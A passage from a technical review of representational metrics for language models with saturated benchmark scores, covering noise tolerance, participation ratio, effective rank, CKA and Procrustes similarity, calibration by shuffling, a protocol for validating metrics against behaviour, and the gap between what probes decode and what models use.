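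Borras and colleagues had also found that networks trained with additive noise learned larger weights, which scaled up the activations and made the signal stronger relative to the noise. In one image classifier, average weights grew to between 13 and 51 times their size when the researchers kept weights between −1 and 1. The classifier used batch normalisation, which rescales activations between layers, so it could enlarge its activations before the noise was added and shrink them again afterwards.

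*APEX* (Ren, Luo and Li, 2026) usually adds noise after every layer at once. For each input, it repeats the calculation up to 1,000 times and records how often the model predicts each class. The escape noise is the smallest noise level σ at which the model makes its original prediction no more than half the time. The output stops depending on the input only at much higher noise, although Reblitz-Richardson describes the escape noise as the level where this happens.

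Escape noise depends on how a network learned its training data. When Ren and colleagues assigned random labels to a growing share of the training images, the average escape noise fell steadily. Individual images that a network had to memorise also tended to have low escape noise. In another test, the network's average confidence rose during training while its escape noise stayed about the same. Ren and colleagues conclude that escape noise reflects the geometry of the representations, not the scale of the logits. However, activation scale in earlier layers could still affect escape noise, because noise of a fixed size does less harm to larger activations.

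| | Critical noise | Walking Noise | APEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the noise goes | Saved vectors from one layer | One layer of the running network | Usually every layer of the running network |
| What is scored | A probe for one property | Task accuracy | How often the original prediction wins |
| Threshold | 0.6 in the fragility study | Halfway between clean accuracy and chance | 50% of runs |
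| Evidence so far | Small language models | Small image and speech classifiers | Image classifiers |

Probing a layer and scoring the model's output can give different results for the same noise. A probe may fail at a low noise level while the output score holds, either because the model doesn't use the probed property or because later layers correct the noise. Scoring the output shows whether the noise matters for the task, but not which information it destroyed. For a saturated benchmark, an evaluator could add normalised noise at comparable layers of each model and record the level at which the benchmark score falls. This would measure how much noise the answers tolerate, without needing a probe.

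*Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (2025) is a small precedent in language models. It added noise to individual layers of DistilBERT, a compact language model, and measured how well the model still recognised names in text. Noise in the early layers generally lowered the score more than noise in the later ones. Without a correction for activation scale, a difference like this could have the same cause as the gradient in OLMo-2 1B.

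Gaussian noise is also unlike most of the changes that occur when a model is in use. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two versions of each of five models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong answers, and trained probes to tell the two versions' activations apart. In four of the models, the probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 within the first three layers. On paraphrases of the same questions, the AUROC dropped almost to chance.

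## Measuring the shape of a representation

Probes and noise tests measure one labelled property at a time. Most of the measures in this section need neither labels nor a trained probe, so they are easy to apply to models with tied scores. They treat a model's vectors for a set of inputs as a cloud of points, and describe how many directions the cloud spreads in or how closely its shape matches another cloud's. But some of them also have a ceiling, and a few large activations or a small sample can affect the result more than any real difference between models.

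### Counting the dimensions in use

A cloud of 4,096-dimensional vectors rarely varies equally in all 4,096 directions. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions, called principal components, in order of how much the vectors vary along them. The variances along these directions are the eigenvalues λ of the covariance matrix. The participation ratio summarises them in one number:

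PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is k. For eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 1, it is 6²/(16 + 1 + 1) = 36/18 = 2. The cloud extends in three directions, but by this measure its variance is as concentrated as that of a cloud with equal variance in two directions and none in the third.

Effective rank is based on entropy. Dividing each eigenvalue by the sum of all the eigenvalues gives its share of the variance, p, and the effective rank is exp(−Σ p ln p). Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) use this version in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*. Eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 1 give an effective rank of 2.4. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, calculate the shares from singular values, which for centred data are proportional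 to the square roots of the eigenvalues. The singular values in the same example are in the ratio 2:1:1, which gives an effective rank of 2.8. Published values are therefore comparable only if they use the same formula.

The participation ratio squares the eigenvalues, so it depends mostly on the largest ones, while effective rank gives more weight to the small ones. With one eigenvalue of 100 and 900 eigenvalues of 1, the participation ratio is 92 and the effective rank is 631. Rotating all the vectors together or doubling their lengths changes neither number.

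Very different clouds can have the same participation ratio. Eigenvalues of 1 and 1, for example, also give a ratio of 2. This is a good reason to report the whole eigenvalue spectrum, or at least several summaries of it, as *Spectral Lens* (2026) suggests.

### When a few large activations hide the rest

Li and Subramani found that very few principal components accounted for 95% of the variance in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia. The number needed rose again in the last layers, so these models seem to compress their representations into a few dimensions and then expand them. Probes could still identify words' inflection accurately from the middle layers.

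The collapse coincided with very large values in a few coordinates. Activations reached about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. If 1,000 uncorrelated coordinates each have a variance of 1, the participation ratio is 1,000. Raising the variance of just one coordinate to 10,000 lowers the participation ratio to 1.2 and the effective rank to 2.5. One unusual vector can produce a variance that large. If a coordinate is 8,000 in one of 1,000 vectors and zero in the rest, its variance is about 64,000.

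A simple check is to repeat the calculation without the outlying coordinates or tokens and report both results. The collapse can matter, though. When Li and Subramani tried to change a word's inflection by adding a vector to its activations, the method worked less well in the layers with the strongest compression.

Directions with high variance aren't necessarily the ones a task depends on. When Li and colleagues removed the 10 highest-variance directions from OLMo-2 7B's representations, accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, fell only from 97.0% to 96.6%. When they kept only those 10 directions, accuracy was 15.5%. The comparison is uneven because the first test left thousands of directions in place, while the second left only 10. Removing 10 random directions would be a useful control.

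### Comparing two representations

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which appeared earlier as an index of similarity, compares how two models relate the same inputs to one another.

1. Run both models on the same n inputs and save the vectors in matrices X and Y, with one row per input. Subtract each column's mean.
2. Calculate XXᵀ and YYᵀ. These are n × n tables that contain the dot product of every pair of inputs in each model.
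3. Multiply the two tables entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by ‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

The result lies between 0 and 1. *POUR* (2025) proves that it doesn't depend on rotation or overall scale. The two models' vectors can have different numbers of dimensions because both tables are n × n.

Procrustes distance rotates or reflects one cloud to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining mismatch. The squared distance is

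d² = min ‖XQ − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖\*

where the minimum is over all rotations and reflections Q, and ‖·‖\* is the sum of the singular values. Researchers usually rescale X and Y first so that ‖X‖ = ‖Y‖ = 1. The squared distance then lies between 0 and 2 and doesn't depend on overall scale either.

Procrustes distance requires vectors with the same number of dimensions. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) meets this requirement by projecting both representations, and treats the number of dimensions as an analysis choice that can affect the conclusion.

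### How a similarity index saturates

CKA can be close to 1 even when two representations differ in most of their directions. For example, if a representation has variance 100 in one direction and 1 in each of 100 others, deleting the low-variance directions removes half the total variance and any property that only those directions encoded. The CKA between the original and what remains is still 0.995. The squared Procrustes distance is 0.59, which is much easier to notice.

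*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) proves that CKA depends on the square of a component's variance, and shows that a score closely related to Procrustes distance depends on the variance itself. A direction with 100 times the variance of another therefore counts 10,000 times as much in CKA, but only 100 times as much in the other score.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested how much of a representation they could delete before a similarity index detected the loss. They removed principal components from the last layer of BERT, starting with the smallest, and counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the typical distance between two models trained from different random seeds. Before the deletions, a probe for sentence sentiment had 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for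 chance. PWCCA is a weighted form of canonical correlation.

| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | About 85% | 70% |
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |

CKA didn't detect the removal of components until only about 23 of the 768 were left, when the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over chance. PWCCA was the most sensitive, but it also varied strongly with the random seed. Its distance between layer 7 of one model and layer 7 of a model trained from another seed was larger than its distance between layer 7 and any other layer of the same model.

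In a broader version of this test, Ding and colleagues correlated each distance with the difference in probe accuracy. For deleted components, the rank correlation was 0.87 for PWCCA, 0.86 for Procrustes distance and 0.75 for CKA. For differences between layers and seeds, with probes for sentiment, it was 0.83 for PWCCA, 0.89 for Procrustes distance and 0.91 for CKA. Procrustes distance was near the top both times, which makes it a sensible default.

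*Geometric Stability* (2026) reports a larger contrast, but the evidence is weaker. When representations were reduced to their top 300 principal components, their CKA with the originals was 0.972 for vision models and 0.993 for language models. A measure of how well one half of a representation's coordinates agrees with the other half fell from 0.732 to −0.136 for vision models and from 0.761 to −0.098 for language models. But the reduced representations also used the principal components as their coordinates, and this rotation can change the agreement between halves without losing any information. The drop therefore doesn't show that CKA missed a comparable loss of information.

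Cosine similarity, which measures the angle between vectors, can saturate too. Korun (2026), in *From Prerequisites to Predictions*, tested GPT-2 small on prompts with too little context, ambiguous prompts, and prompts with unfamiliar combinations of technical terms. The average cosine similarity between the hidden vectors and their five nearest cluster centres was 0.984 or 0.985 for each type of prompt. The vectors' lengths differed slightly more, at 246, 244 and 237.

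Plotting 1 − CKA on a logarithmic scale would spread out CKA values near 1, much as log-odds do for probabilities. It wouldn't make CKA more sensitive to low-variance directions, because their weights would stay the same.

CKA can also change when a network's behaviour doesn't. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) cites work in which researchers altered CKA almost at will without changing what the network did.

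### Similarity by chance

Two unrelated representations can have a high CKA if there are few inputs. For independent, normally distributed vectors, CKA is roughly P/(n + P), where n is the number of inputs and P is the participation ratio, assumed to be the same for both representations. If 4,096 coordinates vary equally, P is 4,096 and the expected CKA is 0.80 with 1,024 inputs and 0.29 with 10,000. If P is 50, the expected CKA is 0.05 with 1,024 inputs.

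Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two reasons why chance makes larger models look more alike. Wider models have more dimensions for the same number of inputs. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, and many studies report only the best-matching pair. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the deeper models are likely to have a higher best score by chance alone.

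A debiased version of CKA corrects for the number of dimensions, although *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) notes that no estimator of CKA is completely unbiased. Gröger and colleagues propose a correction that works for any index and also accounts for the search over layers.

1. Calculate the similarity s of the two representations.
2. Shuffle the rows of one representation, so that its vectors no longer correspond to the same inputs, and calculate the similarity again. Repeat 200 times.
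3. Pool the 201 values and take the 191st smallest as the threshold τ. Unrelated representations would exceed it at most 5% of the time.
4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

If a study reports the best layer pair, each repetition must apply the same shuffle to all layers and also record its best pair. A raw CKA of 0.85 rescales to 0.21 if the threshold is 0.81, and to 0.79 if the threshold is 0.30.

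Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that models' representations become more alike as the models improve. They compared 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model on 1,024 images with captions. Before calibration, CKA correlated with the language model's capability at 0.86, and Procrustes similarity at 0.89. After calibration, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.39.

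Mutual k-nearest-neighbour similarity kept its correlation of about 0.85. This index is the average share of an input's k nearest neighbours that the two models have in common. The share expected by chance is k/(n − 1) for n inputs, whatever the width of the models, or about 1% with 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs. Gröger and colleagues conclude that better models increasingly agree on which inputs are close together, but not on the distances between them.

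Shuffling only tests whether two representations have any relationship. Two language models that read the same text will nearly always pass, even if neither has learned much. To check whether training made them similar, an evaluator should compare them with untrained copies. In Usama and Chang's study, untrained models had a higher CKA than trained ones, so the trained models' similarity would not exceed this baseline.

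Shuffling is also valid only if the inputs are interchangeable. If a dataset contains several paraphrases of each question, the evaluator has to restrict the shuffling so that it preserves these groups.

### Sample size and pooling

The number of inputs affects measured dimension as well as measured similarity. For normally distributed vectors with a true participation ratio of P, a sample of n gives about nP/(n + P). This matters for saturated benchmarks, where errors are rare. If a model makes 30 errors on 1,000 items and P is 50 for both correct and incorrect items, the measured participation ratio will be about 19 for the errors and 48 for the correct answers. Sample size alone would produce this difference, even though the model would seem to use fewer dimensions when it fails. Drawing equal numbers of correct and incorrect items avoids this sample-size effect.

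Some indices need more inputs than others to give stable results. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA was stable with samples of 10,000 images. A version that gives most weight to pairs of nearby points still varied slightly more, even with 30,000.

Generating more tokens does not replace using more prompts, because neighbouring tokens in a text have related vectors. Korun used 15 prompts of each type and generated 60 tokens from each prompt. Treating the resulting 900 tokens for each type as independent inflated the statistical significance by a factor of 4 to 16.

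The method used to turn a text into one vector can also change the result. Li and colleagues use the last token, while Gröger and colleagues average over all tokens in the language models. Averaging reduces the variance in directions that differ from token to token. Suppose each token's vector has 10 directions shared by the whole sentence and 990 that vary independently between tokens, all with a variance of 1. The participation ratio is 1,000 for the last token but 284 for an average over 20 tokens.

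### Testing whether a distinction carries over

Two representations can encode the same property with perfect accuracy but differ in whether that encoding carries over to new conditions. The next table shows vectors for two words in two contexts.

| | Representation A | Representation B |
|---|---|---|
| Word 1, context 1 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Word 1, context 2 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Word 2, context 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
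| Word 2, context 2 | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) |
| Accuracy of a classifier trained on both words | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on the word left out of training | 100% | 50% |
| Cosine between the two context shifts | 1 | 0 |

In A, a change of context shifts both words in the same direction, so a classifier trained on one word works on the other. In B, it shifts them in perpendicular directions, and the classifier does no better than chance. Cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) is a classifier's accuracy on conditions left out of its training. The parallelism score is the average cosine between the shifts. Unlike the other measures in this section, these two need labels, and CCGP also needs a classifier.

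*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) uses both measures to study how models respond to a hidden change of rules. In each trial, the model saw one of four nonsense words, chose "left" or "right", and then saw the outcome. Occasionally, the correct response to every word reversed without warning. A model that inferred the reversal from its first error could respond correctly to the other words without first seeing their new outcomes. Zeng and Wang classified a session as showing inference if accuracy on the first trial with a different word after that error was significantly above chance.

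They ran 30 sessions on each of 11 Llama and Qwen models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and recorded hidden vectors just before each response. To measure CCGP for the hidden rule, they trained a classifier on one pair of words and tested it on another.

| Property and measure | Sessions without inference | Sessions with inference |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden rule, ordinary accuracy | 0.788 | 0.862 |
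| Hidden rule, CCGP | 0.754 | 0.850 |
| Hidden rule, parallelism | 0.407 | 0.495 |
| Word identity, ordinary accuracy | 0.992 | 0.994 |
| Word identity, CCGP | 0.992 | 0.994 |
| Word identity, parallelism | 0.954 | 0.966 |

All three measures of the hidden rule were higher in sessions with inference. CCGP rose only slightly more than ordinary accuracy, which means that much of the difference came from the rule becoming easier to decode at all. For word identity, CCGP was at its ceiling as well, so it can saturate too.

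Parallelism was more informative one token position earlier, before the model had read the current word. There, parallelism rose from about 0.60 in sessions without inference to 0.70 in sessions with it, while ordinary accuracy for the hidden rule rose only from about 0.90 to 0.93. CCGP and parallelism were both higher at this position than after the word, so models have to be compared at the same position.

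Model size could explain part of the geometric difference. Sessions with inference were more common in larger models (the correlation with the logarithm of model size was 0.83), and the permutation test shuffled labels across all sessions instead of within each model. Comparing sessions of the same model would be a stronger test.

Zeng and Wang also tested the link between inference and parallelism in both directions by training the models. Fine-tuning them to predict responses and outcomes raised the share of sessions with inference from 16.2% to 76.1%, and parallelism from 0.481 to 0.638. Training them only to make the shifts more parallel, with no language-modelling objective, raised the share to 43.2%. This second kind of training raised accuracy on the first inference trial by 21 percentage points when applied to the higher layers and 17 when applied to the middle layers. The 5-point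 rise from training the lower layers was not significant.

These results are stronger evidence than the correlation, but they don't isolate the effect of geometry. The training used the true rule on every trial to calculate the shifts, so it also gave the model information about which trials belonged together. A control that used the same labels to separate the two rules without making the shifts parallel would show how much the parallelism contributes.

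### Dimension during training and on later tasks

Effective rank changes during pre-training in ways the loss doesn't show. Li and colleagues tracked OLMo-2 and Pythia models with 1 billion or more parameters. While the loss fell almost steadily, effective rank collapsed early, expanded two- to threefold, and then contracted.

During the expansion, the models' predictions increasingly matched the frequencies of short phrases in the training data. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, improved mainly during the contraction. Effective rank therefore can't serve as a simple score for ability, because a model can have the same effective rank at one point in the expansion and again in the contraction.

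Kulkarni and colleagues tested the link with performance more directly by training 108 models with 4 to 75 million parameters, varying the amount of data, batch size, weight decay and learning rate. They measured the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, which contains an output vector for each token. Better models tended to have a higher effective rank, but 28-million-parameter models with nearly the same loss had effective ranks between 40 and 80. Larger batches raised effective rank without reliably improving performance, and lower weight decay reduced it without consistently affecting performance.

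Earlier work on Pythia blamed low effective rank for small models getting worse late in training. Kulkarni and colleagues found that Pythia-14M's loss rose as its effective rank dropped sharply. But a similar OLMo model reached a low effective rank with no rise in loss, so low rank isn't enough to cause the problem.

Effective rank revealed a weakness in one case. Some models with 4 million parameters and very low effective rank performed well until Kulkarni and colleagues compressed them to lower precision, and then got much worse. A metric for models with tied scores should detect this kind of difference. The pattern was less consistent in the 75-million-parameter models.

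Kulkarni and colleagues found that the effective rank of the last layer's representations hardly varied between training setups and didn't explain the differences in performance. They conclude that none of the geometric measures they tried reliably predicts performance, and recommend comparing only models with matching training settings. Their models are tiny by current standards, so the result may not hold for large ones.

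Comparing models that differ only in their random seed keeps the training settings fixed. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) measured the representations of 25 such BERT models and correlated the results with performance after fine-tuning. It claims to be the first analysis to predict from pre-training which models will do better. With 25 models, though, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.4 to be statistically significant, and fine-tuning each model five times doesn't add independent cases.

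Effective rank can also vary between inputs. *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026) tested whether it shows when a small model should pass a question to a larger one, using a language-inference task in 15 languages. Effective rank had a correlation of −0.127 with the gain in probability from using the larger model. This correlation is highly significant because the sample is large, but it explains less than 2% of the variation in ranks. Effective rank didn't predict whether the answer would change. The small model's confidence did, but it didn't predict the gain in probability.

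The same study shows why evaluators should check for relationships within groups. Most of the apparent relationship between the gain and another geometric measure, the spread of the vectors' angles, disappeared once the analysis controlled for language.

### Choosing a measure

| Question | Measure | What it ignores | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many directions account for most of the variation? | Participation ratio | Rotation and overall scale | Outliers and the number of inputs |
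| How widely does the variation spread, including small directions? | Effective rank | Rotation and overall scale | The formula, outliers and training settings |
| Do two clouds have the same overall shape? | Procrustes distance after rescaling, with CKA for comparison with older work | Rotation, reflection and overall scale | Shuffled inputs, untrained models and different seeds |
| Could linear probes read the same information from both? | Canonical correlation | Every invertible linear map | Many more inputs than dimensions, and noise in small directions |
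| Do two models place the same inputs close together? | Mutual k-nearest neighbours | Any change that preserves each input's nearest neighbours | The value of k and the chance level |
| Does a distinction carry over to new conditions? | CCGP and parallelism score | For parallelism, rotation and overall scale | Ordinary accuracy, token position and model size |

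## Testing whether a representational metric tracks behaviour

An evaluator who adopts a representational metric because accuracy has saturated can't use that accuracy to check the metric. Suppose 12 models have true accuracies close to 98%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points between models, and a 500-item test measures each one with a standard error of 0.6 points. Real differences account for only a fifth of the variance in the observed scores, so even a metric that tracked true accuracy perfectly would have an expected correlation of only about 0.45 with them. A low correlation therefore wouldn't be evidence against the metric, and a high one would show only that the metric agrees with scores that can't tell the models apart.

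The check needs a validation outcome, which is a behaviour that still varies among the models.

### Outcomes that still vary

| Validation outcome | What it can show | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on harder items | Whether the metric tracks ability above the old ceiling | The harder items may require a different skill |
| Accuracy on shifted inputs, such as rewordings or cases where a shortcut fails | Whether the metric detects that models reach the same answers by different rules | A result for one kind of shift may not hold for another |
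| Performance after fine-tuning | Whether the metric tracks how easily a model learns new behaviour or loses old behaviour | The learning rate and training data affect the result |
| Performance after compression | Whether the metric tracks how well answers withstand small changes to the weights | Model size may affect both the metric and the damage |
| Behaviour at later checkpoints | Whether the metric changes before the behaviour does | Many quantities rise or fall steadily throughout training |

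The best outcome to predict is the one closest to the decision being made. A developer who plans to compress a model should count the answers that change after compression, while one who expects users to word questions unusually should test reworded questions. The outcome also must not follow from the metric by definition. For example, critical noise would automatically predict the same probe's accuracy under noise.

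If a metric and an accuracy score both rise at every checkpoint, their rank correlation is 1 even if they are otherwise unrelated. Forty checkpoints from one training run also provide evidence about only one model. A better design is to calculate the metric at the same early step in many runs and test whether it predicts each run's final accuracy better than the loss at that step does.

### A protocol for the test

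1. Fix the metric before looking at the outcome, including the formula, layer, token position, normalisation, inputs and any threshold.
2. Write down which changes should move the metric and which should not, then check both.
3. Test the metric on models that played no part in its design, including at least one new family.
4. Compare its predictions with those of simple measures, such as model size, loss and the average margin on the saturated benchmark.
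5. Calculate the uncertainty with model families, not individual models, as the units.

The first step guards against chance findings from trying many metrics. With 12 independent models, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.59 to be significant at the 5% level. If an evaluator tries 24 independent metrics unrelated to the outcome, at least one will pass that threshold about 71% of the time. Trying several layers and normalisations of one metric has a similar but weaker effect, because the results are correlated.

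In the second step, for example, deleting the directions that a probe relies on should lower a normalised noise measure, but doubling a layer's activations and halving the weights applied to them should leave it unchanged.

A metric's failure to track behaviour on held-out models is weak evidence against it if there are few models. A metric whose true rank correlation with behaviour is 0.6 would reach significance on 12 models only about half the time. Raising that rate to 80% would take about 20 independent models.

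Simple predictors such as model size can explain a high correlation between a metric and an outcome. Suppose each correlates with the logarithm of model size at 0.8. They would then correlate with each other at 0.64 even if the metric contained no information beyond size, and with 12 models this would be statistically significant. If the observed correlation were 0.70, the partial correlation, which removes the part that size explains, would be 0.17. The metric should also be compared with predictors based on outputs. In the study of latent state stability, the internal measure added almost nothing to an output-based predictor of failures.

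Related models also provide less evidence than the same number of independent models. Suppose the 12 models come from four families of three, and models from the same family correlate at 0.7 on both the metric and the outcome. Together they provide about as much evidence as six independent models, which raises the threshold from 0.59 to about 0.89. If the models within each family were practically identical, the evaluator would have only four independent cases. Even a perfect ranking of four cases has a p-value of 0.083, because 2 of the 24 possible orders are perfect or perfectly reversed.

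An evaluator can calculate a confidence interval by resampling whole model families. With only three or four families, that interval is unreliable, so it is better to plot every model and report the correlation within each family as well.

### What tests of similarity measures have found

Ding and colleagues treat a similarity measure like a statistical test. It should be sensitive to changes that affect what a network can do, and specific, which means that it ignores changes that don't. They score a measure as follows:

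1. Collect representations that differ in some respect, such as the layer or the random seed.
2. Choose the representation with the best performance as the reference.
3. For each of the others, calculate its distance from the reference and the difference in performance.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the distances and the performance differences.

The earlier results for deleted components and different layers used probe accuracy to measure performance. Ding and colleagues also used the whole model's accuracy on shifted inputs, which doesn't involve a probe. The table gives their rank correlations, averaged over layers.

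| Models | Outcome | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 BERT models with different fine-tuning seeds | Sentence pairs where shared words mislead | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| 100 BERT models from 10 pre-training and 10 fine-tuning seeds | Pairs that test antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| The same 100 models | Pairs that test numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| 100 image classifiers with different seeds | Corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.04 | Not available |

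The first row is the closest to a saturated benchmark. All 100 models had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and they performed similarly on ordinary test pairs. On pairs such as "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge", where the words match but the second sentence doesn't follow, accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. The distances came from the models' representations of ordinary sentences, but they contained information about this failure that accuracy on ordinary pairs didn't reveal.

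This is encouraging, but it isn't yet a way to predict behaviour. A correlation of 0.55 accounts for about 30% of the variance in ranks. The reference was also the model with the highest accuracy on the misleading pairs, so an evaluator would have to know those accuracies before choosing the reference.

These results also showed that the seed affected models' behaviour on shifted inputs, and that some of the measures' sensitivity to seeds reflected this difference. Ding and colleagues had first counted such sensitivity as an error, because they assumed that a good measure should treat models from different seeds as nearly identical. The second step of the protocol should therefore use measured behaviour wherever possible, rather than a guess about which changes matter.

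None of the measures did well in the last three rows. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have varied less there, or that variation from pre-training and fine-tuning may be harder to capture together. They also warn that ordinary p-values are invalid for the 100 models in the middle rows, because those models share only ten pre-training seeds.

A larger benchmark, *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), makes it harder to recommend any one measure. It runs 24 measures through six tests on 14 architectures for text, images and graphs. Two tests check whether a measure tracks differences in behaviour between models trained from different seeds. The other four check whether it detects a difference that the researchers created, for instance by training some models on random labels. The table shows results from five of the tests for BERT on a sentiment task. Jaccard similarity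 measures how much two models agree on each input's nearest neighbours.

| Test | CKA | Procrustes, rescaled | Procrustes, size kept | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks differences in accuracy | −0.06 | −0.14 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Tracks differences in output probabilities | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Separates models by the share of random training labels | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Separates models by their use of a shortcut | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
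| Separates models by changes made to their training data | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.39 |

The first two rows are rank correlations. The others are areas under the precision–recall curve, where 1 means the measure separates the groups perfectly.

The first two rows probably differ because they use different behavioural outcomes. Ten models that differ only in their seed are likely to have similar accuracies, so much of the difference between any two is noise. Their output probabilities differ on every item, even when their accuracies are tied. Comparing outputs item by item is therefore a better way to validate a metric on closely matched models.

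The two Procrustes columns differ only in whether the researchers first rescaled the representations to the same overall size. This normalisation lowered the score for detecting random labels from 0.86 to 0.49. It was necessary for comparing noise tolerance, but it can remove information that is useful for another purpose.

Across all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Klabunde and colleagues recommend CKA or the related distance correlation for language models. Ding and colleagues had found Procrustes distance more consistent, so neither study settles which measure to use for a new outcome.

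Ten models make 45 pairs, but each model appears in nine of them, so the pairs aren't independent. A permutation test for significance should therefore shuffle the models rather than the pairs.

Combining layers may help. Khandaita and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, convert each layer's similarities between inputs into transition probabilities, multiply the resulting matrices from several layers, and compare the products for two networks with CKA. On Ding and colleagues' two difficult language tests, this raised the rank correlation from at most 0.24 to 0.41 for antonyms and from at most 0.12 to 0.20 for numbers. (These figures assume that two column headings in the paper are the wrong way round, as the matching figures in the original study indicate.)

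The gains in the larger benchmark are less consistent. For differences in accuracy, the new measure scored 0.43 on BERT, compared with 0.35 for the best existing measure, but on SmolLM2, a newer language model, it scored only 0.58 compared with 0.57. The best choice of layers also depended on the test. Khandaita and Gerken used layers spread across the network to track accuracy and the deepest layers to track outputs. If they chose the layers using the same results, part of the improvement comes from that choice. A test on new models with the layers fixed in advance would show how much of the improvement remains.

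Testing a representational metric on models that clearly behave differently is more informative than testing it on models with equal scores. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) found that models with highly similar representations nearly always had similar accuracy, but that models with similar accuracy often had dissimilar representations, so a metric that reports a difference between two models with equal scores may be right. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* explains that when two models behave differently, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference in behaviour.

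Another kind of test checks whether a measure groups models by family. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) found that stricter measures did this better but acknowledges that the criterion rests on human intuition. Models from different families can converge on similar representations. Grouping models by family also doesn't show that a measure tracks behaviour, since models in the same family may share an architecture and still fail on different inputs.

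### Why a decodable property may go unused

Metrics based on probes can also mislead because a probe may read a property perfectly from a layer even though the model never uses that property to produce its answer. Belinkov traces this to the training procedure. The researcher trains the model on one task, saves its activations, and trains the probe on another task, so the probe's score does not depend on the model's output.

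*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tested this with tasks that made a property useless. For example, if every sentence in a model's training data is in the past tense, tense can't help the model choose between answers. Probes recovered tense, subject number and object number about as well whether or not a model's task required them. This held even when the models learned their word vectors from scratch, so the information hadn't simply come from vectors trained on other text.

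A high probe score is therefore poor evidence that a model uses a property, but how easily the property can be extracted may still be related to the model's behaviour. Belinkov cites a 2021 study by Lovering and colleagues in which properties with a shorter description length had more influence on models' predictions. That result supports description length as a candidate metric, though it would need to be tested on each new property and task.

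The most direct way to test whether a model uses a property is to change the representation and observe the output. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes a property, such as a word's part of speech, from BERT's representations and measures how its word predictions change. One way to remove a property is to train a linear probe, delete the direction it uses, and repeat until no linear probe succeeds. The study found that a probe's accuracy on a property didn't show whether the model used that property for its predictions.

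Later studies found mismatches in both directions between what probes can read and what affects a model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. Researchers patched the activations at one position, replacing them with those from another image, and checked whether the model's count changed. In the middle layers, activations at the objects' positions influenced the count even though probes could barely read it from them. In the final layers, probes read the count accurately from the same positions, but patching them had no effect, so an evaluator who relied on the probes would have picked the wrong layers.

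*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) reports both cases within one language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The model's activations contained readable representations of how unexpected the latest token was and how uncertain the model was about the next one. Pushing the activations towards states associated with high or low uncertainty hardly changed the uncertainty of the output, but the representation of surprise did affect it. Two properties can thus be readable from the same layer while only one has much influence on the output.

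A probe at its ceiling reveals little about where a model uses the information the probe detects. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe on Chameleon-7B, a model trained on text and images, scored 1.000 at all 32 layers. But interventions along one direction that separates visual from linguistic representations mattered far more at layer 5 than at any other layer. A weaker probe that could read only that direction narrowed the search to the first 16 layers but couldn't single out layer 5.

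A probe that reads information the model uses may also read much that the model doesn't use. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that detects true statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few learned features. The features most aligned with the probe overlapped by only about 12% with those the model relied on most, and the rankings of features by alignment and by importance had a correlation of 0.10.

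| Features removed | Outputs changed |
|---|---|
| Used by both the probe and the model | Up to 27% |
| Used only by the probe | 6% |
| Random features, in equal number | 1% |

Removing the features that only the probe used mainly affected the probe's output. A metric based on the probe's margin could therefore change because of features that have little effect on the model's answers.

### Objections to removal and patching

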